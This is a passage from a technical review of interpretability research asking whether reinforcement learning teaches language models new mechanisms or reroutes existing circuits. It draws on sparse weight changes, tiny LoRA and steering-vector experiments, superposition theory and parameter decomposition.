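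In one of the two layers, they had also swapped the positions of the attention heads. The overlap would have fallen there even if RL was adjusting a circuit, because the circuit would have moved with its heads. The other layer is more informative because its heads stayed in place. Suppose a head copies information in the form of two numbers, a and b. It could instead use (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with its output weights adjusted to give the same result. A change to a alone in the first version becomes a change to both numbers in the second. The head's output is the same either way, but training changes different weights. We therefore can't reliably infer which computation has changed from which individual weights have changed.

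### Training a random 1% of the weights

The experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the changed weights needed a control that trained an arbitrary set of other weights. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) did something close to this in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest, and ran RL on maths problems or on sorting names alphabetically. They repeated this with 20 different random selections, and nearly all of them matched or beat RL on all the weights.

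Any two of these selections shared only about 0.5% of their weights, as expected by chance. So although ordinary RL runs tend to change the same weights, they don't need to.

The method worked roughly as well as full training with as little as 0.05% of the weights, but performance dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training also collapsed more often than usual. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or harder tasks might behave differently.

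When only 1% of the weights were trained, the best learning rate was 100 times the one for full training. To see why this makes sense, suppose 100 inputs always rise and fall together, and a unit adds them up, each multiplied by its own weight. Raising all 100 weights by 0.001 changes the unit's output by the same amount as raising one of them by 0.1. The higher learning rate also makes updates less likely to be lost to rounding, because a step of 0.0001 is large enough to change a stored weight of 0.02.

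Adewuyi and colleagues argue that only a few directions of change in the weights matter for the model's behaviour. In the sorting task, they estimated that the gradients lay mostly in about 44 directions. Adjusting 5 million randomly selected weights is more than enough to move the model along all of them.

This result and the finding that RL's changes have almost full rank could both be true, because the two papers measured different things. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the total change over a whole run and counted every direction, however small its contribution. Adewuyi and colleagues measured gradients and counted only the directions that contribute most. A few important directions plus many negligible ones would fit both results.

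### Similar scores with far fewer changed weights

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. Most RL on language models uses AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale steps this way, so weights with tiny gradients barely move.

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared plain gradient descent with AdamW in reinforcement learning on maths and code. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 70.0% on a set of maths and science tests after plain gradient descent and 69.5% after AdamW. Plain gradient descent had changed about 0.01% of the weights, while AdamW had changed about 9%.

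They suspect that AdamW enlarges small updates enough for them to survive rounding. Results from two intermediate methods support this. The method that scales each weight's step as AdamW does changed even more weights than AdamW, while the one without this scaling changed about as few as plain gradient descent.

The rank of the weight changes also depended on the optimizer. With AdamW, it took an average of 88% of the maximum number of directions to account for 99% of the change in each weight matrix, compared with 26% for plain gradient descent.

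The number of changed weights probably reflects the rule for updating them more than the size of the circuit that RL adjusts. A different rule can produce the same gain in the same model while changing hundreds of times fewer weights, and the circuit is unlikely to be hundreds of times smaller just because the rule changed.

### The same weights in different directions

If separate RL runs adjusted the same circuit in the same way, averaging the resulting models should preserve most of what they learned. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that it often doesn't. Two 7-billion-parameter models, trained by RL from the same base model, scored 87% and 91% on GSM8K, but the averaged model scored 82%, below the base model's 86%. Averaging two SFT models that had scored 87% and 86% produced a model that scored 94%. These were published models with different training data, so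 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

Wu and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two RL runs moved the weights. The cosine similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer, so the changes were almost unrelated. Wu and colleagues conclude that each run finds its own "shortcut", which seems to conflict with the claim that different runs change a common subnetwork.

Their figures suggest how both findings can be true. RL changed 14% of the weights in one model and 23% in the other. By chance, about 3% of the weights would have changed in both models, but 11.5% did. The two runs moved about half of these shared weights in opposite directions, as we would expect if the directions were random. This pattern makes sense if the pretrained weights and rounding largely determine which weights can change visibly, while the data and the model's own attempts determine the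 direction.

Not every pair of models fits this pattern. Training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths and another on code changed many of the same weights, and only about 10% of those moved in opposite directions. Averaging the two models still reduced accuracy on a coding test to 15%, compared with 37% for the code model, so conflicting directions can't be the only reason averaging fails.

Unrelated weight changes also don't prove that the runs built different circuits. In the example with 100 inputs, one run could raise the first weight and another could raise the second. The two changes would share no weights and have a cosine similarity of zero, but they would have the same effect on the unit.

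### What a count of weights can say about rerouting

Researchers identify a circuit by testing what each of its parts does. We can't tell from a list of changed weights what each part does, which components use the weights together, or what would happen if we restored some weights to their old values.

We also can't tell from the number of changed weights whether training added a new mechanism or rerouted existing ones. Suppose the model in the red and fox example has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and attention heads that each work with 128. Training could add a new mechanism by storing a direct entry from red to fox in a single MLP unit, which has about 8,000 weights for reading and writing. Rerouting information by changing where one head attends could involve far more weights, about a million.

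Even a very sparse update can be large enough to contain a new mechanism. Plain gradient descent changed roughly 800,000 weights in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. That is twice the number of weights in the two-layer network where Cabannes and colleagues found a complete circuit for working through a list.

Sparse weight changes also don't show that a model has learned to compose skills. In Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 91% of a model's weights stayed the same when it was fine-tuned on its own correct answers, without RL. The same kind of training hardly taught Yuan and colleagues' model to compose their string functions. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that one of the preference-based algorithms changed more than 90% of the weights when the training text was unfamiliar to the model. They conclude that the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model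 would already write.

These results support the view that RL usually changes a network only slightly. RL is therefore unlikely to rebuild the network's existing skills from scratch, which fits the finding by Rojas Nunez and colleagues that RL preserved more of a base model's circuit than SFT did. Rerouting requires the old components to keep working as before, and small changes make that easier. But a new circuit could also form alongside the old ones without disturbing them. None of these studies trained a model to chain skills it was known to have, so they don't show whether a model learns to compose by rerouting existing circuits or by forming new ones.

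## How small a trained addition is enough?

Adewuyi and colleagues matched ordinary RL by training as little as 0.05% of a model's weights, but that is still about 750,000 weights in a model with 1.5 billion. Other researchers have frozen all the original weights and trained only a small addition. This tests more directly whether training has to build new mechanisms, because the old ones stay in place and the addition has little room for more.

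### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced the smallest such addition, TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA trains at least 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. TinyLoRA instead starts from the two strongest patterns in each weight matrix W, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The changed matrix is

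W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

V contains the two directions that the patterns read, U contains the two they write, and Σ contains their strengths. The Ps are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Training can strengthen or weaken the two patterns, or make the input to one also produce the output of the other. But the addition reads and writes only directions that the matrix already uses heavily. Many matrices share the same trained numbers, so 13 numbers can affect the whole network.

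Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Training them with RL on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers instead raised it to 95%, and training just one added about 4 percentage points.

However, Morris and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same model scored 88.2% on the same test before any training. The weights are the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompt or the scoring method. Going by the higher score, the model could achieve most of the improvement from 76% to 91% without training.

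The harder tests are more informative. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on more difficult maths problems.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

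On average, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Morris and colleagues, who tested only maths, suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training changes only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

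### Why supervised fine-tuning needs a larger addition

Training 13 numbers with SFT on written solutions brought GSM8K accuracy to only 83%, and training 120 brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues found that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

They explain this by how much information the model has to learn under each method. If the model makes k attempts at a problem during RL and each is marked right or wrong, the marks contain at most k bits of information. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, that is at most 90,000 bits over the whole run. Features of the attempts that are unrelated to success tend to cancel out. SFT instead trains the model to predict every token of the example, including its wording and layout, and a tiny addition may use up its capacity on these details.

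This explanation is plausible, but RL also trains on the model's own text, whereas SFT used solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if SFT used the model's own solutions. Testing this matters because Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the text largely determined how many weights changed.

### Reinforcement learning on steering vectors

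TinyLoRA still changes what each weight matrix computes. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the matrices fixed and uses RL to train one steering vector per layer. Each layer adds its own vector at every position, and the vector is the same for every problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

Across four models and two sets of maths problems, the steering vectors recovered about 80% or more of the gain from full RL, and sometimes exceeded it. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1% to 70% on GSM8K with them, compared with 76% after full RL. The 1% starting score probably doesn't mean the model couldn't do the arithmetic, because the reward required the answer to be in a particular kind of box. Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the model already has, but they reach this conclusion by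 assuming that a steering vector can only amplify existing features.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), examined what the vectors do. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests. The model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, except in the second column, where it always picked the most likely token.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, most likely token | Steering vectors | Full RL |
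|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors recovered about 97% of the gain from full RL. But always picking the most likely token was enough to get about a third of that gain in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama. Much of Llama's gain from RL on these tests may therefore have come from choosing tokens less randomly.

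### A first word and a push through the MLP

Sinii and colleagues then trained a vector in one layer at a time. The vector in Qwen's last layer closed just over half of the gap to full RL. No later layer can process it, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. Its main effect was to make the solution start with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and had a smaller effect.

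The vector in the second-to-last layer passes through one more attention part and one more MLP. When the vector skipped the attention part, it kept over half its benefit in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, the rest came from what one head copies, not from where any head attends. Because the vector is the same at every position, copying it adds the same contribution wherever the head attends. A new vector trained just after the attention part worked equally well. The new vector favoured "To", line breaks and Python's comment symbol, "#", and it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution".

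These effects look more like a change in when the model writes out a solution than a change in how it routes information internally. The vectors mainly make the model more likely to produce text that tends to start or continue a worked solution, which its existing heads can read once it is written. If training had taught the model to send the result of one step to a new place, we would expect some heads to attend to different positions, and the benefit to disappear when the vector bypassed those heads.

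A vector added earlier in the network has more chance to change attention, though only in a limited way. Suppose a later head scores how relevant position j is to position i by calculating xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where the xs are residual stream vectors and H combines the head's weights. Leaving out normalisation and the layers in between, adding a steering vector s to both positions gives

(xᵢ + s)ᵀH(xⱼ + s) = xᵢᵀHxⱼ + xᵢᵀHs + sᵀHxⱼ + sᵀHs.

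The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the head converts its scores into proportions. The third term changes position j's score by the same amount for every i. The vector could therefore make the head attend more to numbers in general, but it couldn't directly make the head match each number to its function.

In Qwen, the best single vectors were in the middle layers and reached about 40%, compared with 29% for the last layer. Sinii and colleagues found the middle-layer vectors harder to explain, so the evidence for a changed trigger comes from the two layers where vectors can affect the output in the fewest ways.

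### Constant vectors in image models

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (November 2026) reported a similar result for image-generating models in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They trained steering vectors to make an untuned model imitate one tuned by RL. The vectors were the same for every prompt, but they recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gains from RL in six image models. In one model they contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that RL had trained.

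The gains included correctly written text in the image and prompts that ask for several objects. Meral and colleagues also tested 146 prompts on which the untuned model had failed in all three attempts. On a fourth attempt it succeeded on 15% of them, and the vectors recovered 98% of RL's large gain on these prompts. So the result holds for prompts that the model rarely solves, but not for ones it can never solve. Putting several objects in one picture is also different from applying one skill to the output of another.

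In these models, the vectors acted through attention, which carries information from the parts of the network that represent the prompt to the parts that represent the image. When the researchers replaced this information with what it would have been without the vectors, only 21% of the gain in writing text remained. The RL-tuned model also lost most of its gain under this test. So a constant vector can change the information that existing attention heads carry, and the frozen network can turn that vector into a different change for each prompt.

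The vectors did less well at imitating models that SFT had taught to draw new people. They recovered 68–83% of that gain, less than a LoRA of the same size. The untuned model couldn't draw these people, so to recover even 68%, the vectors must have contained some information about their faces rather than only selecting existing abilities.

### The argument from size

These experiments may seem to show that the model already had the new ability. The argument is that a few bytes can't specify a new algorithm and the rest of the network is frozen, so the bytes must select an algorithm the network already contains.

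The small size of a trained addition is good evidence against explanations that require it to store a lot. If a fact takes about 20 bits, TinyLoRA's 208 bits could hold about ten facts. They couldn't hold a second copy of a large store of knowledge, or a table of answers to thousands of maths problems.

The argument from small size is weaker against a small new mechanism, because the length of an instruction depends on what the system carrying it out already contains. In a programming language that already has f and g, the expression g(f(x)) takes only seven characters, even if nobody has ever combined the two functions. A network that contains both skills might also need only a few numbers to connect them. A small addition therefore doesn't show whether training switched on an existing connection or created a new one that needs few numbers to specify.

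A trained addition can be a tiny fraction of a model's size and still have plenty of room for new algorithms. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1, using a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest ordinary kind. It recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on a set of science questions. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that could still be nearly 10 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits of storage per parameter in a smaller Qwen model. At that rate, 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes.

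Unlike a steering vector, this LoRA can also respond to its input. Each of its 448 parts measures how strongly one direction is present and writes another direction in proportion. Removing all the parts in attention layers lowered accuracy but left the model better than before training, whereas removing all the parts in MLP layers eliminated most or all of the gain. This suggests that the MLP parts mattered more than the attention parts, but it doesn't show whether the MLP parts triggered existing computations or performed new ones.

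Some researchers measure what a model learned in bits instead of counting parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) compares how well a model predicts its training answers during training and after it. If encoding the answers takes 1,000 bits with the model still in training and 900 with the finished one, training extracted 100 bits of general structure. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can bring out much of a model's performance when the ability already exists, and that teaching a new ability produces a different pattern. In related work, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of a performance gap by training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters. But a small new connection between two old skills would also take few bits, so it could look like an ability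 that was there from the start.

### How much did the models have left to learn?

The maths results don't even require a new connection. If a problem takes five steps and errors are independent, raising each step's reliability from about 95% to 98% raises overall accuracy from about 77% to 90%. Training 13 numbers produced roughly that improvement on GSM8K. The starting score on AIME was much lower, at 3.3%, but Yue and colleagues show that untrained models can often solve such problems in some of their attempts.

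Maths tests also don't show whether the model had to combine skills in a new way. To test that, researchers have to teach the model the skills and keep the tested combinations out of its training.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, came close to this. They trained a small 40-layer transformer on four tasks: sorting a list in ascending order, sorting it in descending order, adding 1 to each number and adding 2. They then froze the weights and trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input in every layer. A prefix can draw attention away from the input, but within the same layer it can't change how a head divides the remaining attention. If α is the share of attention that a one-vector prefix takes and t is the head's normal output, the new output is

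αWᵥs + (1 − α)t,

where Wᵥs is a fixed vector that comes from the prefix.

The network initially scored 0% on sorting a list and then adding 1 to each number. With a trained prefix of 12 vectors per layer, it reached 93%. A prefix of the same size reached only 1% on replacing each number with how often it appears in the list, which required a new skill. This is good evidence that a small prefix can get a frozen network to combine two skills. But adding 1 to every number doesn't change their order, so the network could do either step first or do them partly in parallel.

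Petrov and colleagues also provide a direct counterexample to the argument from size, showing that what a network can learn from an addition depends on where the addition acts as well as how large it is. A four-layer version of the network again scored 0% on the counting task with a trained prefix, but reached 92% with a rank-1 LoRA that had exactly as many parameters.

### New tasks in a frozen recurrent network

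*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) reports a similar test on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating one internal state. The networks learned simple tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a direction and later pointing that way. An extra input specified which task to do. For a new task, the researchers trained only the vector through which this input affects the network's units, typically 128 or 256 numbers, and froze everything else.

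The new task was to remember a direction and later point the opposite way. Networks that had already learned these two skills in separate tasks learned the new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues traced this to the reuse of existing patterns of activity, which they call dynamical motifs. For example, the network stored the remembered direction as a position on a ring of stable states, and it used the same ring in the new task. The input vector only had to move the network's state to where each existing motif could operate.

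Petrov and colleagues trained the addition on the same combination they tested, as did Driscoll and colleagues. No study of TinyLoRA, steering vectors or rank-1 LoRA described above tested one addition on some combinations of known skills after training it on others. Yuan and colleagues' string functions would allow such a test. Researchers could freeze the model after it had learned the single functions, train a TinyLoRA on some pairs of functions and test it on the rest. They could repeat this with a model that had never learned one of the functions, to measure how much of the missing skill the addition could supply by itself.

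That comparison is necessary because a frozen network can sometimes gain a new skill. Driscoll and colleagues also tested networks that had learned to remember directions but never to point the opposite way. These learned the new task more slowly and less reliably, but some did learn it. They reused the old ring for memory, while their response to the stimulus followed a motif that the earlier tasks hadn't used. Training had changed only the input vector, not the connections between the units.

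## Is the distinction well defined when circuits share the same weights?

The definitions of a new mechanism and of rerouting both assume that a network has separate parts. We can say that training sent new information to an existing component only if we know which components existed and what each one computed. But a trained network has no marked boundaries between its circuits, and many circuits may use the same weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, call this sharing of weights circuit superposition. They think it is very likely in real networks, because fully separate circuits would take up too much room.

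### More features than dimensions

Superposition was first an idea about how networks store features. Suppose a network has one number, h, to record whether each of two features is present. It can set h to the first feature minus the second, so that h is 1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, as it is when neither is. If each feature independently appears in 2% of inputs, both appear in one input in 2,500.

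*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this example to show that the readout method matters too. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. A 2022 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread gave a network two dimensions for five features. When the features were often active together, the network stored only the two most important. It stored more than two when each feature was rarely active, with some interference between them.

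### More functions than neurons

Storing features this way doesn't show that a network can also compute with them. The standard test case is the logical AND, which is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1). A network with a separate neuron for each pair of 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can check for every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if only a few features are active at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer detects whether features 3 and 8 are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. If features 3 and 20 are present instead, only the few of those neurons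 that are also connected to 20 fire, so the average stays near zero.

They state that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for all the pairs of m features, even when the features are in superposition. For 1,000 features, that is about 100 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. One of their theorems lowers this to about √m for a single layer, or roughly 32 neurons. But Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the omitted logarithmic factor in the simplest version of the construction is about 25 billion. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows in very large networks and doesn't predict what a real layer of 100 neurons can do.

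Sharing neurons also doesn't remove the need for parameters. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a network able to compute any chosen list of k pairwise ANDs needs at least about k log k bits of parameters, although a layer can store the k results in about log k neurons. Researchers at Apollo Research similarly found that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on total parameter count, not neuron count. Johnston and colleagues could therefore look for a second copy of a set of facts by measuring storage, because the copy takes up room even if it shares every neuron with something else.

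### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggests that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

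Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the network's advantage. The network's design had accidentally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the network did well by fitting this mixing rather than by computing the extra functions. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it on clean targets.

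But a different training objective likely did produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. This can change which solution has the lower loss. Suppose one solution has an error of 1 on half of the functions and 0 on the others, while a second has an error of 0.75 on all of them. The first has the lower average squared error (0.50 against 0.56), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.32 against 0.50).

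When trained on squared errors, their network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well, although its outputs were about 19% too small. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the network's strongest output was the second function's in every pair they tested.

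*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026) reports a second small network that seems to compute in superposition, though its mechanism isn't fully understood. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the pairwise ANDs themselves and describes dense circuits. So trained networks can compute more functions than they have neurons, but whether they do depends on the task and the loss. Language models are trained with a different loss from the two compared here, so these results don't show how common such computation is in language models.

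If circuits commonly share neurons, a neuron can't be assigned to a single skill. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, any change that joined two functions would involve neurons that already serve about ten other functions, and ablating one of those neurons would damage every function it serves.

### From u to v

The problem remains even if we know exactly what training changed. Suppose skill f writes its result into the residual stream h as au, where a is the size of the result and u is a direction of length 1. Skill g reads along another direction of length 1, v, so its input is v · h. If u and v are at right angles, g receives nothing from f. Training then gives a layer between them the rank-one matrix D = vuᵀ, whose output the layer adds to the stream. Applied to f's result, it gives

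D(au) = v(u · au) = av,

and g now receives a.

D can be described as a connection between two old parts. It carries f's result to where g takes its input, and f and g still compute what they did before, so this is rerouting. But D also reads u and writes v, which no part of the network did before, and that makes it a new mechanism. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of its version of LoRA in this second way. Each has one direction that determines when it acts and another that it adds to the model's activations.

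We could also count D as part of g. With D in place, g's input is

v · (h + Dh) = v · h + u · h = (v + u) · h,

so g now reads along v + u, and one of the old components has changed. Or we could count D as part of f, which now writes a(u + v) instead of au. All four descriptions refer to the same weights, so no experiment can tell us which is right.

When training adds more than one connection, the number of connections doesn't determine what they connect. Suppose training adds v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ, which carries u₁ to v₁ and u₂ to v₂. The same matrix also carries (u₁ + u₂)/√2 to (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 to (v₁ − v₂)/√2. We could describe the change as two connections between known skills or as two new parts that each handle a mixture. Masiak and colleagues mostly remove this ambiguity by adding a ReLU to the LoRA and allowing only its strongest parts to act on each token, but this works only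 for models trained with their method.

Superposition also makes the wire leak. Suppose an unrelated feature has a direction w of length 1 that overlaps u by 0.1, so u · w = 0.1. When that feature is active with strength b, the matrix gives

D(bw) = v(u · bw) = 0.1bv,

so g receives it at a tenth of its strength. If 20 such features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the leaks typically add up to about 0.45, nearly half the size of a real result of 1. A comparison of connections before and after training could therefore find many new weak ones, although training added only one matrix.

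The network could block small leaks with a neuron that computes ReLU(u · h − 0.3). A leak of 0.1 then has no effect, while a result of 1 still gets through as 0.7. Errors would otherwise build up in Hänni and colleagues' deep networks, so these alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors. But a neuron with a threshold tests whether a result is present before passing it on, which makes it harder to treat as just a connection. So in a crowded network, even simple rerouting may need some new computation.

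### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who compare circuits also assume there is one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible subset of its neurons and connections as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found on average about 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

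These interpretations can differ on whether the network composes skills. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", which combines an OR gate with an AND gate, or as "A without B, or B without A", which needs two gates of a different kind. If a network already had the OR and AND gates before it learned XOR, the first interpretation makes XOR look like a new connection between existing parts, while the second makes it look like a new mechanism.

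Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts also left more than one interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Because one network can have many interpretations, comparing a circuit from before training with one from after could show a difference even if the weights hadn't changed.

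In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a similar question about language models. The models directly answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt asking only the first step (here, who the main character is). This usually made the model rank the bridge entity, Simba in this example, above the correct answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

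| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two groups with no neuron in common each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Several groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons pushes the answer towards Simba by 1, and a total push of 4 is enough to change it. The 12 neurons then contain three separate groups of four that can each change the answer, even though all 12 carry parts of one signal. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did mostly add up in this way, and that separate groups were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, so that a smaller push was enough to change it.

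Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can look essential to a skill without carrying the skill's content. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions, so the experiment gave no sign that they stored any particular capital.

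### When rerouting could explain anything

Rerouting becomes too easy to find if we may define the old parts however we like. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020) that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that classifies images about as well as a smaller trained network. Malach and colleagues proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. In both cases, the subnetwork comes from choosing which connections to keep, without training any weights.

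If removing some connections counts as rerouting because the weights of the others don't change, then we could describe almost any skill as a rerouting of random parts, and we would learn nothing from the claim that a model learned to compose by rerouting.

Hänni and colleagues prove a related result that needs no pruning. In a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear readout can find the AND of every pair of features. For any given pair, some neurons give both features weights of the same sign, and others give them weights of opposite signs. When only one feature is present, the two groups respond equally on average. When both are present, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so subtracting the second group's response from the first's reveals the AND. If a network "has" every function that we can read from it, then even an untrained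 network has the AND of every pair of features.

A sensible restriction is to count only functions that affected the network's output before training. Hänni and colleagues warn that finding a concept with a probe isn't strong evidence that a model uses it. The restriction excludes the ANDs in a random layer, but it might also exclude the backtracking signal in Ward and colleagues' base model, unless that signal had some effect other than backtracking.

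We can also distinguish rerouting from new knowledge by counting information. There are 1,000! ways to match 1,000 colours with 1,000 animals one to one, so a table of one such matching takes about 8,500 bits to specify. Adler and Shavit's lower bound uses the same kind of counting. Someone who produces this table by pruning a random network has to supply those bits by choosing which connections to keep, so the choice contains the new knowledge. But a connection from f to g can be the same whatever their two tables contain. Rerouting is therefore a meaningful explanation if we limit how much information the new route may carry.

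### Parts chosen by the shortest description

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's real parts by looking for the shortest description of how it works. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into several lists of the same length, called parameter components. These have to meet three conditions:

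1. They add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
3. Each is as simple as possible, which means it involves few directions and few layers.

Circuits can share weights and still be distinct because each weight is the sum of contributions from different components. A weight of 0.5, for example, might be 0.3 from one component plus 0.2 from another. A component can also spread over several heads or layers, so researchers don't have to assume that each head is a separate component.

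*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same three aims in a method that works on larger networks. It checks which components an input needs by randomly weakening the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which replaces much of this random testing with a search for the most damaging combinations. Suppose two components cancel each other on some input. Removing both changes nothing, so a lenient test would classify both as unnecessary. Adversarial parameter decomposition classifies both as necessary, because removing either one alone would break the output.

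Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found interpretable components in its attention layers, often spread over several heads. They also used their understanding of the components to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons.

For composition, this would give researchers a list of parts that doesn't depend on where they draw the boundaries. They could decompose a model before and after training and look for components with no earlier counterpart. In the u-to-v example, they would probably find D as a separate component, since f and g each work without it and only composed questions need it.

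But we couldn't tell from this whether D is a new connection or a new component. In parameter decomposition, every component is a set of weights, so a new connection is also a new component. The method can determine which components a network has, but almost any change would then count as a new mechanism.

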